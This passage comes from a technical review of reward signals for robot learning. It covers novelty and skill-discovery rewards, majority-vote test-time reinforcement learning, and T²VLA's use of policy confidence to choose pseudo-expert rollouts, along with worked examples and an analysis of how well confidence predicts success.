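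*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, and *H*(*Z* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. DIAYN also rewards randomness in the actions, so that each skill visits as wide a range of states as it can while remaining recognisable.

Four skills that push the cube to four corners of the table would earn the maximum reward, but so would four skills that hold the hand at four different points in the air and never touch the cube. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) shows this more generally with two sets of skills that have equal mutual information, although one explores much more. The reward can even discourage exploration. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that skills earn the most in known states where they are easy to tell apart, and nothing in states that no skill has visited. *Intrinsic Motivation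 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DIAYN also pushes skills away from states they might usefully share. For example, putting a cube in a container and handing the cube to a person begin with the same grasp.

*METRA* (2023) asks for skills that lead far apart, where the distance between two states is the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one to the other. This measure works with camera images because it does not depend on how different two images look. An encoder φ maps states to points, under the constraint that successive states *s* and *s*′ lie at most one unit apart:

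‖φ(*s*) − φ(*s*′)‖ ≤ 1

Each skill is now a direction *z*, and the reward is the progress made in that direction:

*r* = (φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)) · *z*

A hand that hovers in one place or swings back and forth earns no total reward, as with potential-based shaping. A movement that keeps making progress for 100 steps can earn up to 100. Because the encoded space has few dimensions, training gives priority to the behaviours that travel furthest in it. That is a better default than four poses in the air, but the arm's furthest-travelling behaviour may still not involve the cube.

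*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a close relative of METRA and finds that varied skills help the encoder recover the true state of a simulated body, up to a linear transformation. A robot could use such an encoder for many later tasks. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) left DIAYN out of their comparison on small grid puzzles because it had performed poorly in the study whose protocol they followed.

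### Putting the cube in and taking it out

Suppose two laboratories have identical robots, tables, cubes and containers. Each attempt starts with the cube inside or outside the container at random. One laboratory wants the cube to end up inside, and the other wants it outside. The physics is the same in both laboratories, a given policy would produce the same images, and the models trained on those images would be the same.

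The formula for *R*_nov(τ), the total novelty reward for a rollout τ, does not depend on which laboratory the robot is in. Policies therefore rank the same by expected *R*_nov in both laboratories, and training produces the same policy in both, apart from chance differences between runs. The cube finishes each rollout either inside or outside, so that policy's success rates on the two tasks add up to at most 100% and average at most 50%.

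A written instruction does not help the policy if the reward ignores the instruction, because nothing in training then connects the words with outcomes. The same is true of rewards for variety. One of DIAYN's skills might leave the cube in the container, but somebody would have to try the skills to find out which one. This argument assumes that the policy starts without knowledge of the task. A policy trained by imitation has already learned something about the task from its demonstrations, so its confidence can carry information that novelty lacks.

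Results from video games seem to contradict this. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments and used the game scores only to evaluate them. Agents using the inverse-model version of curiosity scored higher than random play in about 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, breaking bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict, while running out of lives brings back the familiar full wall. An agent that seeks unpredictable scenes therefore has a reason to keep the ball in play.

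Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because designers arrange games so that progress leads to new sights. If so, the environment already contained information about the task. Where score and novelty are less closely related, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. Nobody has arranged a workbench to make the inside of a container more interesting than the floor. In the same study, curiosity led a simulated four-legged robot on a track to learn something like walking, but the reward did not favour walking along the track over any other direction.

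The researchers also had to hide the end of each game from the learning algorithm, to keep task information out of these experiments. In Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for it to learn to get a high score. In LIBERO, a rollout's length can similarly reveal whether it succeeded.

### What skill discovery guarantees

A robot might still prepare for an unknown task by learning varied skills before it receives the task reward. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) worked out how useful this preparation is when the method maximises *I*(*S*; *Z*).

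A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state, with earlier steps counting more when there is a discount factor. For example, a cube might be on the table, in the container or on the floor. A policy that keeps the cube in the container is the point (0, 1, 0), and one that divides the time equally is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The points that the robot can achieve form a polytope, which is a shape with flat sides. For any task reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner of the polytope, and every corner is best for some reward.

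The skills that maximise mutual information all lie at corners, so each is optimal for some task, but there are usually too few of them to cover every task. Mutual information is the average divergence between each skill's distribution of states and the average distribution over all skills. At the maximum, every skill in use must be equally far from that average. The average has |*S*| − 1 free coordinates, where |*S*| is the number of states, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so |*S*| skills are enough to determine all the unknowns. The method therefore finds at most |*S*| different skills, except in special cases where more corners happen to be equally distant.

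The number of corners can be as high as |*A*|^|*S*|, where |*A*| is the number of actions. On a grid with 20 squares and four moves, there are at most 20 skills but up to about 1.1 trillion potentially optimal policies. Adding more labels produces duplicate skills. Trying every skill and keeping the best one will therefore give a suboptimal policy for many tasks.

The positive half of the theorem concerns the skills' average state distribution ρ as a starting point for further learning. Suppose that an adversary chooses the task reward after skill discovery has finished. The learner then moves from ρ to a new distribution ρ\* and pays

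(best achievable reward − reward under ρ\*) + *D*_KL(ρ\* ‖ ρ)

The learner's cost has two parts. The first is regret, the reward that the learner fails to obtain. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner has had to move from its starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that starting from the skills' average gives the lowest worst-case cost, which equals the maximum of *I*(*S*; *Z*).

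If the robot can keep the cube in any one of the three states, skill discovery finds the three corners, whose average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The KL divergence of any corner from this average is log 3, or about 1.10. A starting point that kept the cube in the container 98% of the time, and in each of the other states 1% of the time, would lower the divergence to 0.02 for the container task but raise it to log 100, or about 4.61, for the table task. The even split is best for someone who knows nothing about the coming task and wants to limit the worst case. A laboratory that knows it wants the cube in the container would do better with the lopsided start.

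The guarantee also depends on an idealised learner that can move directly from one distribution of states to another. A real algorithm changes the weights of a network and has to collect data to learn how those changes affect where the robot goes. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic for this reason. The theorem shows that skill discovery is useful preparation in principle, but not how much training it would save on a robot.

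### Manipulation after free exploration

In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022), a simulated arm played with several objects. Several copies of a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, learned from the arm's experience, and the arm earned reward where their predictions disagreed. The models represented each object and its relations to the others separately, which led the arm to start handling objects early. After this free play, a planner used the models to stack, flip, place and throw objects without further training. People still had to supply the planner with a reward for each task. A 2025 successor, *SENSEI*, adds a vision-language model's estimate of which scenes are interesting, which brings outside knowledge into exploration as well.

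In *PlayPolicy*, He, Dou and colleagues (2026) had a physical robot hand explore freely without a novelty reward. They argue that curiosity does not steer a robot towards safe contact with objects. They trained a policy to imitate a few minutes of aimless human play with a cube. The policy then played by itself for hours to supply data for a world model. At test time, the play policy proposed many short sequences of actions, the world model predicted their results, and the controller carried out the sequence expected to bring the cube closest to a target orientation.

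The hand had two minutes per attempt and started more than 90° away from the target. These are the percentages of attempts that came within a given angle of it:

| Controller | Within 23° | Within 34° | Within 46° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random joint movements | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random cube rotations | 6.3 | 11.4 | 17.5 |
| Play policy without a target | 20.9 | 38.3 | 54.1 |
| Play policy with world model and target | 68.6 | 90.0 | 97.1 |

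When the robot played without a target, the cube passed near the requested orientation quite often, and much more often than under random rotation at the same average speed, so the play evidently included useful movements. To select among those movements for a purpose, the robot needed a target and a formula that scores closeness to it, and it tracked the cube's position with a camera and printed tags. The project therefore avoided a hand-tuned dense reward for training, but still used an environment-defined measure of the goal.

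Curiosity can also help a robot find a success signal that it would otherwise never reach. In *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*, Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2023) combined RND with a single reward of 1 for completing the task. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical robot with wheeled legs. Without a failure, it opened push doors more than 15 times in a row and moved packages more than five times in a row. These test series are short, but they show that a novelty reward can replace the guidance engineers usually provide through a dense reward, while the success signal still defines the task.

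A different approach replaces the task reward with one example of the desired result. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated arm one observation of a block at its target position. Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a network to distinguish states reached later in the same rollout from states in other rollouts. The network's score estimates how likely an action is to lead to a given state, and the policy chooses actions that score highly for the goal. The arm learned to move its hand, then push the block, then pick it up, all before it first placed the block successfully.

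The three researchers said they had no clear theory of why this worked. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) partly explains it. The learned representation acts as an implicit reward that encourages the agent to explore until it reaches the goal and to return there afterwards.

This method needs no dense reward or success check during training, which removes much of the engineering described earlier. It still needs the goal state, which is task information because the robot's behaviour depends on whether the goal observation shows the cube inside or outside the container. A goal state can also specify details that may not matter, such as where the arm should finish.

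### Mixing novelty with a task reward

When a task reward is available, the usual approach is to add the two:

*r* = *r*_task + λ*r*_nov

The weight λ is hard to choose. Suppose that success with the cube earns 1 and ends the attempt, and that exploring earns an average weighted bonus of 0.02 per step. With 200 steps left, exploring earns 4 in total, so the agent does better by putting off success. The problem shrinks as the novelty wears off, but noise may keep the bonus high. The RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge behaved similarly. Once they had collected the points they could get reliably, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations stayed novel because the agents seldom reached them.

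Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured how much such bonuses change an agent's final behaviour. They used five grid puzzles and tested bonuses for rarely visited states, randomness in the policy, and prediction error in the style of Pathak and colleagues. PPO could often solve four of the puzzles without a bonus, so for those four they compared how often agents visited each square with and without one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). The average difference ranged from 0.27 for the prediction-error bonus in an empty room to 0.99 for the randomness bonus in a puzzle with two doors. It is hard to judge how large these differences are without knowing how much two ordinary runs differ from each other.

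The changes in behaviour sometimes improved performance. In a small puzzle with a key and a locked door, PPO failed in two of ten runs without a bonus, but learned faster and succeeded in every run with the visit-count bonus. In a larger version, only agents with the visit-count bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs. In a four-room puzzle, however, all three bonuses lowered the average task reward, and agents with the randomness and curiosity bonuses spent too long searching rooms. The researchers also tested a correction that, like potential-based shaping, guarantees that the best policy stays the best. With the visit-count bonus, the correction raised the number of successful runs in the large key puzzle from four to six, but lowered it in the two-door puzzle from ten to seven.

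One response is to let novelty influence the policy only as long as it costs no task reward. In 2022, Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, stated this as a constrained problem. The policy should maximise the mixed reward, subject to earning as much task reward as the best policy trained for the task alone. Nobody knows that best value in advance, so their algorithm, EIPO, trains a task-only policy alongside the mixed one and compares them. The mixed policy learns from

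(1 + α)*r*_task + *r*_nov

α rises when the policy earns less task reward than the other policy and falls when it earns more, which gives novelty more weight. In the cube example, α = 4 would make success worth 5, more than the 4 from further exploration.

Across 61 Atari games, the estimated probability of beating training on the game score alone was 0.49 with RND added and 0.65 with EIPO. RND helped greatly in a few games and did harm in others, and none of the fixed λ values tested on a smaller set of games worked well in all of them. EIPO did about as well as ordinary RND in the games where exploration was hardest, so its gains elsewhere do not seem to have worsened its results in those games.

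In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) use intrinsic rewards to direct exploration and the task reward to determine what the policy learns from it. Their algorithm makes several copies of the current policy and trains each for five updates on its own intrinsic reward, which pushes the copies towards different distant parts of the environment. It then measures the task reward each copy earns and works backwards through the five updates to find how the original policy should change to make the copies more successful. Copies that earn more task reward have more influence on this change.

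This algorithm had or tied for the best final performance in all nine simulated environments. Most were mazes, but one required a robot arm to move its hand to a target. In the arm task, PPO alone made moderate progress, but PPO with a newer form of RND added to the task reward learned nothing. The quality of the intrinsic rewards mattered less than one might expect. When Cho and Tran replaced them with the outputs of a random network, performance fell in one maze and stayed about the same in another. The arm task did not involve handling an object, and Cho and Tran leave dexterous manipulation to future work.

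## How can a trained policy's own rollouts be turned into a reward?

A policy trained on demonstrations makes some movements more probable than others, so its own attempts may contain evidence about which ones went well. Language-model researchers had already used a vote to build a reward from such evidence.

### Majority voting in language models

*TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025), trains language models on the same mathematics problems used to test them, without giving them the answers. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions, and a short program extracts their final answers and finds the most common one. Solutions with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition.

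At the start of training, the majority answer on these problems matched the true answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the true answer to a problem is 70, and eight solutions give 24 twice and six other wrong numbers once each. The vote picks 24, so the other six solutions earn 0, as they would if the program had the true answer. Six of the eight rewards are therefore correct.

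The 92% overstates how well the reward works, because training builds on the few wrong rewards. Both solutions that end in 24 get an advantage of +1.73, so the update makes 24 more probable. If one of the other solutions had reached 70, the update would have made 70 less probable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop that can follow, in which a popular wrong answer earns reward and then takes a larger share of the next vote. The vote also discards any information in the minority answers, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and on hard problems one of those answers may be correct.

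Voting therefore works best where the model is already fairly competent. Zuo and colleagues split 500 problems into five difficulty levels and trained a smaller model separately on each. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still no formal account of when such labels are reliable.

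### From answers to movements

Voting requires answers that can match exactly. Two solutions that both end in 70 agree even if their reasoning differs. A 40-second attempt at the cube task consists of 200 actions with seven numbers each, and no two attempts will share all 1,400 numbers. The natural "final answer" of a rollout is the cube's final position, but determining that requires the same success check that the reward is supposed to replace.

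Grouping similar movements and counting those as votes would not fully solve the problem, because quite different movements can complete the same task. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration the robot grasped the can, carried it and put it down, but after training on a success signal, the policy pushed the can into place instead. Both methods earn the same success reward, although their arm movements have little in common.

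*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) divides the intrinsic rewards used for language models into those based on agreement among samples, such as voting, and those based on the model's certainty. Certainty suits robots better because it doesn't require matching answers. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) rewards a robot policy at every step when most of its probability falls on a few actions, and combines this with outside supervision of subgoals. Chen and colleagues' *Trust Your Instincts* introduces T²VLA ("test-time VLA"), which uses certainty only to choose one rollout and then scores the others by how closely they resemble it.

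### Choosing a pseudo-expert

A round of T²VLA starts with eight attempts at the same instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT, a discrete-action VLA, Chen and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 1.6, which makes the attempts more varied by sampling less probable actions more often.

Each rollout then gets a confidence score:

*c* = (1/*T*) Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *ℓ*)

Here *T* is the number of steps in the rollout, and the sum runs over the actions the policy chose. A score of −0.9 means the policy gave those actions a geometric mean probability of about 0.41. Without the division by *T*, longer rollouts would score lower simply because they are longer. At −0.9 per step, 200 steps add up to −180 and 300 steps to −270.

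Continuous-action VLAs refine noise into a movement step by step, and Chen and colleagues use one chosen step to compute a stand-in for the movement's probability. At that step, the policy predicts a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, for each number in the next, slightly cleaner version of the movement. The software computes the log-likelihood of each number in the version that actually came next, adds these up, and averages the totals over the rollout. The result measures how consistent the refinement was, not how probable the finished movement is, but this is enough because T²VLA only uses it to rank rollouts.

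The rollout with the highest score becomes the pseudo-expert for that instruction, without any check that it succeeded. Before building the method, Chen and colleagues found that rollouts with higher confidence succeed more often, and the method relies on this pattern.

A group of eight rollouts may contain no good attempt, so the software also keeps a pool of the five most confident pseudo-experts so far for each instruction. An early mistake made with high confidence can stay in the pool until the software finds five pseudo-experts with higher confidence.

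### Comparing two movements

Two arms can follow the same path at different speeds. A step-by-step comparison would count the slower arm as wrong at almost every step. T²VLA therefore uses dynamic time warping, an older technique for comparing sequences that lets one step in the first sequence match several in the second, as long as both stay in order, and finds the matching with the smallest total distance.

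Take a hand that moves along one line, and let the pseudo-expert's positions be (0, 0.5, 1.0). A second hand waits for one step and then makes the same movement, (0, 0, 0.5, 1.0). Warping matches both of its zeros to the pseudo-expert's single zero, and the distance is 0. A third hand stops halfway, (0, 0.5, 0.5). The software compares it with the pseudo-expert by filling in a table:

| | Pseudo-expert at 0 | Pseudo-expert at 0.5 | Pseudo-expert at 1.0 |
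|---|---|---|---|
| Third hand at 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Third hand at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third hand at 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each cell holds the gap between the two positions plus the smallest value among the neighbouring cells above, to the left, and diagonally above and to the left. The bottom right cell is the warping distance *D*, here 0.5. The similarity is

Sim = 1 / (1 + *D*/*L*)

where *L* is the length of the longer sequence. The second hand scores 1, and the third scores 1/(1 + 0.5/3), or about 0.86. For real rollouts, the software first rescales every dimension of the action to run from 0 to 1, so that a dimension with large numbers does not dominate. On one pair of rollouts in the paper, warping gave a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for step-by-step matching.

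Chen and colleagues describe the sequences as poses of the hand, but a LIBERO action is a change in pose plus a gripper command, as RLinf's *RL with LIBERO Benchmarks* specifies. If the software warps these changes directly, the score would treat a hand that moves 1 cm per step for 10 steps as a perfect match for one that does so for 20 steps, although the second hand travels twice as far. Adding the changes up into positions first would avoid this.

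### From similarity to a policy update

Every rollout now has a similarity to the new pseudo-expert, *s*_new, and a similarity to whichever member of the pool it resembles most, *s*_pool. The reward blends them:

*r*_sim = *w*·*s*_new + (1 − *w*)·*s*_pool

*w* = (*c*_new − *c*_min) / (*c*_max − *c*_min), limited to the range from 0 to 1

where *c*_min and *c*_max are the lowest and highest confidence scores in the pool. If they are −1.2 and −0.8 and the new pseudo-expert scores −0.9, then *w* = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A rollout with similarities of 0.86 to the new pseudo-expert and 0.94 to the pool earns 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.94 = 0.88.

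The algorithm adds the new pseudo-expert to the pool before it computes *w*. A new pseudo-expert with higher confidence than any before it therefore gets a weight of 1, and one outside the top five gets 0. Any new pseudo-expert in the top five is compared with itself in both terms, so it earns the maximum similarity reward of 1.

The software then penalises drift from the starting policy. At every step it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy's action probabilities and the starting policy's, adds these up over the rollout, and subtracts 0.02 times the sum. With a divergence of 0.01 per step, a 500-step rollout loses 0.1 and a 200-step rollout loses 0.04. A gap of that size between similarity scores is easily large enough to reorder a group, so the penalty also favours short rollouts once the policy has begun to change.

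GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages. If the eight rewards are 1.00, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.80, their mean is 0.89 and their standard deviation is about 0.057. The pseudo-expert gets an advantage of about +1.94, and the least similar rollout gets about −1.58. The update moves the policy towards the pseudo-expert about as strongly as it would towards a real success, whether or not the cube reached the container.

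When Chen and colleagues used the confidence score itself as the reward, performance improved at first but later fell below its starting level.

### Which parts of the design matter

Chen and colleagues tested variants of the method on LIBERO-Long with OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 86.5% of attempts before this training. Comparing rollouts only with the new pseudo-expert raised success to 94.5%, comparing them only with the pool raised it to 93.0%, and the blend raised it to 95.3%. The blend's 0.8-point lead over the new pseudo-expert alone is weak evidence that blending helps, because each figure has a standard error of about one point if it comes from 500 test attempts, the usual 50 for each of ten tasks.

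The size of the pool had a larger effect. Success was 93.4% with three members, 95.3% with five and 91.4% with ten. Chen and colleagues explain that a small pool covers too few ways of doing the task, while a large one keeps outdated rollouts from a weaker policy. Pools of three and ten also did worse than no pool at all, so a laboratory adopting the method for a new robot might have to tune the pool size.

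They also tried six rules for setting *w*:

| Rule for the weight on the new pseudo-expert | Success (%) | Early collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 88.3 | Yes |
| 1 if its confidence is at least the pool's average, otherwise 0 | 87.5 | Yes |
| 1 unless its confidence is more than 2 below the pool's average | 90.0 | No |
| S-shaped curve, steeper for below-average confidence | 91.4 | No |
| S-shaped curve around the pool's average | 92.6 | No |
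| Position between the pool's lowest and highest confidence | 95.3 | No |

In the two collapsed cases, performance broke down within the first 100 epochs of training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to abrupt shifts in the learning signal. That is plausible for the second rule, whose weight jumps between 0 and 1, but a constant weight of 0.5 never shifts. Constant weights of 1 and 0 are the two single-reference variants, which reached 94.5% and 93.0%. It is hard to see why a steady mixture of two signals that each work should fail, and the collapse may have another cause, such as bad luck in a single run.

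T²VLA removes the five weighted terms of the cube reward but adds four design choices: a pool size, a blending rule, a temperature and a penalty coefficient. These at least carry over between tasks, since Chen and colleagues list one group of settings for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO.

### Near misses that look like successes

The similarity score in T²VLA depends on how the arm moved and not on what happened to the objects, the reverse of the LIBERO goal predicates of Liu and colleagues. What follows is an inference from the formulas, not a result that Chen and colleagues report.

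Suppose the software rescales a 50 cm range of hand positions to run from 0 to 1, and in the pseudo-expert rollout the robot picked up the cube and put it in the container. In a second rollout, the robot makes the same movement 2 cm to one side, so its fingers close beside the cube and it carries nothing to the container. The rescaled distance from the pseudo-expert is 0.04 per step, so the similarity is 1/1.04, or about 0.96. In a third rollout, the robot succeeds, but its hand travels 5 cm higher than in the pseudo-expert rollout for half of the time. The average distance is 0.05 per step and the similarity is about 0.95, so the successful rollout earns slightly less reward than the failed one.

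Such errors are common in practice and were the most frequent fault in the German cell. A policy with camera input may detect the miss and try again, which would change its movements and lower the similarity. The score can also be useful on average even if it doesn't catch near misses. Chen and colleagues found that rollouts from GR00T, a continuous-action VLA, generally succeeded more often when they were closer to the pseudo-experts.

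A related weakness is that the pool sorts rollouts by instruction and not by where the objects stood. LIBERO provides 50 starting layouts per task (*From Reasoning to Action*, 2026), and RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, varies the scene much more. Chen and colleagues start all RoboTwin rollouts in a group from the same scene, which keeps the comparison within the group fair. But a pseudo-expert from an earlier round may have reached for a cube that stood 10 cm further left than in the current scene, and the rollout that resembles it most will be reaching for the wrong place. Taking the closest of five pool members reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

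Rewarding a policy for resembling a pseudo-expert also discourages new solutions. In the can-and-pot task, a policy that pushed the can would score poorly against a pseudo-expert that carried it, even though pushing was quicker. In the cabinet-opening task described earlier, where robots learned to kick the door, discouraging new solutions would be an advantage.

### When the simulator ends the rollout

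If episodes end on success, the success check can affect T²VLA's reward through rollout length. Chen and colleagues say only that "environment termination" sets the length, but related work ends episodes on success. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, the source of the OpenVLA-OFT policy that Chen and colleagues start from, Li and colleagues run each rollout until it completes the task or reaches the step limit. Their code drops a simulated scene as soon as it is marked done. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) describes the same rule for all the LIBERO suites it uses, and in *From Reasoning to Action* the success checker also ends the episode.

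If Chen and colleagues kept the rule that a rollout ends on success, successes and failures could differ greatly in length. LeRobot, an open-source library for robot learning, lists the longest demonstration in each suite as 193 steps for Spatial, 254 for Object, 270 for Goal and 505 for Long. Chen and colleagues cap OpenVLA-OFT's rollouts at 500 steps. On the Spatial suite, a successful attempt at the demonstrators' pace would end before step 200, while every failure would run to 500. The gap would be smaller on the Long suite, where some successes would take nearly 500 steps.

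A rollout's length can affect the reward through the confidence score, the similarity score and the drift penalty. For example, two rollouts might both average a confidence of −0.8 per step for 180 steps. In the first, the cube then lands in the container and the simulator stops. In the second, the cube bounces out and the arm spends another 320 steps in unfamiliar situations, averaging −1.3. The second rollout's confidence score falls to −1.12, although the policy was equally confident in both until the outcome was decided. The similarity score also falls if the arm wanders during the extra steps, because each step has to match some pose in the shorter reference, but an arm that freezes in its final pose adds no distance. The drift penalty grows with every step.

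Chen and colleagues state that they used the simulator's success results only to monitor training, and kept them out of the updates. The success flag can still affect training, though, because it influences when a rollout stops. The size of this effect is unknown. One way to measure it would be to run every rollout for the full 500 steps, successful or not, and compare the results.

The same ambiguity affects a failure case in the paper. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, T²VLA lowered performance on LIBERO-Long, and a plot from the start of that run shows that the selected pseudo-expert covered only a short path. Chen and colleagues conclude that a weak policy is most confident in short, familiar movements. But if rollouts end only at success or the step limit, one that ended early would have been a success, so the arm more likely moved only a short distance before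 reaching the limit.

On a physical robot, no simulator ends the attempt. A person who presses stop when the cube lands in the container is supplying a success label. Running the robot for the full 60 seconds every time would avoid this, but the confidence score would then include whatever the robot did after finishing the task.

### What the demonstrations supply

Even without a leak, T²VLA depends on demonstrations. Li and colleagues report that the VLA behind OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 0% of LIBERO attempts before training on LIBERO demonstrations. One demonstration per task raises the average to 48.9%, and the full set of 50 per task raises it to 91.0%. The demonstrations show people completing the task, so the movements that become probable under the policy mostly lead to success. Confidence measures how close a movement is to those movements, given what the camera shows.

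A confidence reward can therefore distinguish the two laboratories' tasks, which a novelty reward could not. If one laboratory's demonstrations show the cube going into the container and the other's show it coming out, the two starting policies will have high confidence on different rollouts, so the same reward code will train different behaviour.

Training with a success signal also depends on the starting policy, but less heavily. On five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, Li and colleagues found that such training left a policy with no demonstrations at 0% success. It raised a policy with 100 demonstrations per task from 7.3% to 25.4%, and one with 1,000 from 28.2% to 50.4%. One success in a group of attempts is enough with a success signal, because the signal reliably identifies it. T²VLA also requires the policy to be more confident in that success than in the other seven attempts.

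That requirement is hardest to meet when the policy makes a consistent error. Suppose it has learned to open the gripper slightly too early, so that the cube usually hits the container's rim. The policy may well be most confident in the attempts that repeat this error most closely. A rare attempt in which it releases the cube slightly later would count as a deviation, whereas a success signal would reward that attempt the first time it happened.

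## How well does a policy's confidence predict success?

T²VLA trains a policy to move like its own most confident rollouts, which helps only if those rollouts tend to succeed. Chen and colleagues found that they do. Other researchers, using the same simulator and similar policies, have found that confidence ranges from a useful predictor of success to little better than guessing. The findings differ partly because a confidence score that is good for one purpose can be useless for another.

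### Calibration, ranking and the top choice

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the probability of success, so that 80% of rollouts with a score of 80% succeed. A score ranks well if successes tend to get higher scores than failures, whatever the exact values. Researchers usually measure ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. For choosing a pseudo-expert, it only matters whether the top-scoring rollout in a group of eight succeeded.

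Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A forecast of 0.5 for every attempt is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank anything. A forecast of 0.9 for every success and 0.8 for every failure ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated, since none of the attempts with a forecast of 0.8 succeed. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, combines both properties. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, split it into two parts:

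Brier score = E[(*F* − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)]

Here *F* is the forecast and η is the actual success rate among attempts that received that forecast. The first part measures calibration error, and the second measures how mixed the outcomes are among attempts with the same forecast. The constant forecast scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The forecast that ranks perfectly scores 0.325 + 0, which is worse, yet using it to choose the pseudo-expert would always select a successful attempt if the group contained one.

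ROC-AUC can also be high when the top choice is a failure, or low when it is a success. Suppose a group has four successes and four failures. If one failure ranks first, followed by all the successes and then the other failures, the ROC-AUC is 75%, but the pseudo-expert is a failure. If one success ranks first, followed by all the failures and then the other successes, the ROC-AUC is 25%, but the pseudo-expert is a success.

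T²VLA needs a confidence score that ranks the best attempt first within each group. The score must also rank attempts fairly well across groups, because the method compares pseudo-experts from different rounds in its pool. Chen and colleagues point out that the score does not need to be calibrated. The method currently takes a pseudo-expert from every group, even when all eight attempts failed. A calibrated score could improve it by giving a reliable probability of success, so the software could skip groups whose best attempt was unlikely to have succeeded.

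### The measurements behind T²VLA

In 2,000 OpenVLA-OFT rollouts on LIBERO, Chen and colleagues found that success became more common as the average log-probability rose. They saw the same pattern in StarVLA, another discrete-action VLA, and in rollouts where a learned world model generated the camera images. It also held on LIBERO-Long for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that succeeded in only about 17% of attempts.

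A good ranking may not be enough when the success rate is 17%. If each attempt has a 17% chance of success, about 23% of groups of eight contain no success, and even a perfect ranking would choose a failure from those groups. If the most confident attempts succeeded twice as often as average, two-thirds of the pseudo-experts would still be failures. The one-shot policy on LIBERO-Long, which T²VLA made worse, had this 17% success rate.

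The most direct evidence on whether high-confidence rollouts succeed comes from GR00T, the continuous-action VLA. About 64% of its 2,000 rollouts on LIBERO-Object succeeded, compared with 96% of the high-confidence rollouts chosen as pseudo-experts. Confidence evidently identified good examples for a policy of this strength. Some successful rollouts had low confidence, so the method would never choose them, but this does little harm as long as the ones it does choose are successes.

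Chen and colleagues also checked whether the pattern holds during training. On LIBERO-Spatial, the correlation between confidence and success was 0.58 for the starting OpenVLA-OFT policy, 0.80 after 100 training steps and 0.86 after 200. They saw no sign of growing overconfidence, although a longer run might have shown some.

These correlations can be much higher when they compare averages over rollouts with similar confidence than when they compare single rollouts. If the success rate rises evenly from 60% in the least confident tenth of rollouts to 80% in the most confident tenth, the correlation across the ten averages is 1, but the correlation across single rollouts is only about 0.14.

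Differences between tasks can also produce a correlation between confidence and success. Suppose a policy has an average log-probability of −0.5 on an easy task, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and −1.5 on a hard task, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Even if confidence is unrelated to success within each task, the pooled rollouts will show a strong correlation. T²VLA chooses pseudo-experts separately for each instruction, so in this example its choices on the hard task would succeed only 30% of the time.

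*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) examined a standard way of testing uncertainty scores, using SmolVLA, a continuous-action policy, on LIBERO-Long. It found that the tests mostly rewarded a score for recognising which tasks the demonstrations covered well. They only weakly tested how well a score ranked attempts within a task, because chance variation in execution hid most of the repeatable differences. The 96% figure avoids this problem if the GR00T pseudo-experts were the most confident rollouts for each instruction. If they were the most confident across all ten tasks, easy tasks may account for part of the figure.

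All of the evidence for T²VLA's score comes from one research group, three policies and simulated rollouts.

### Comparing rollouts of equal length

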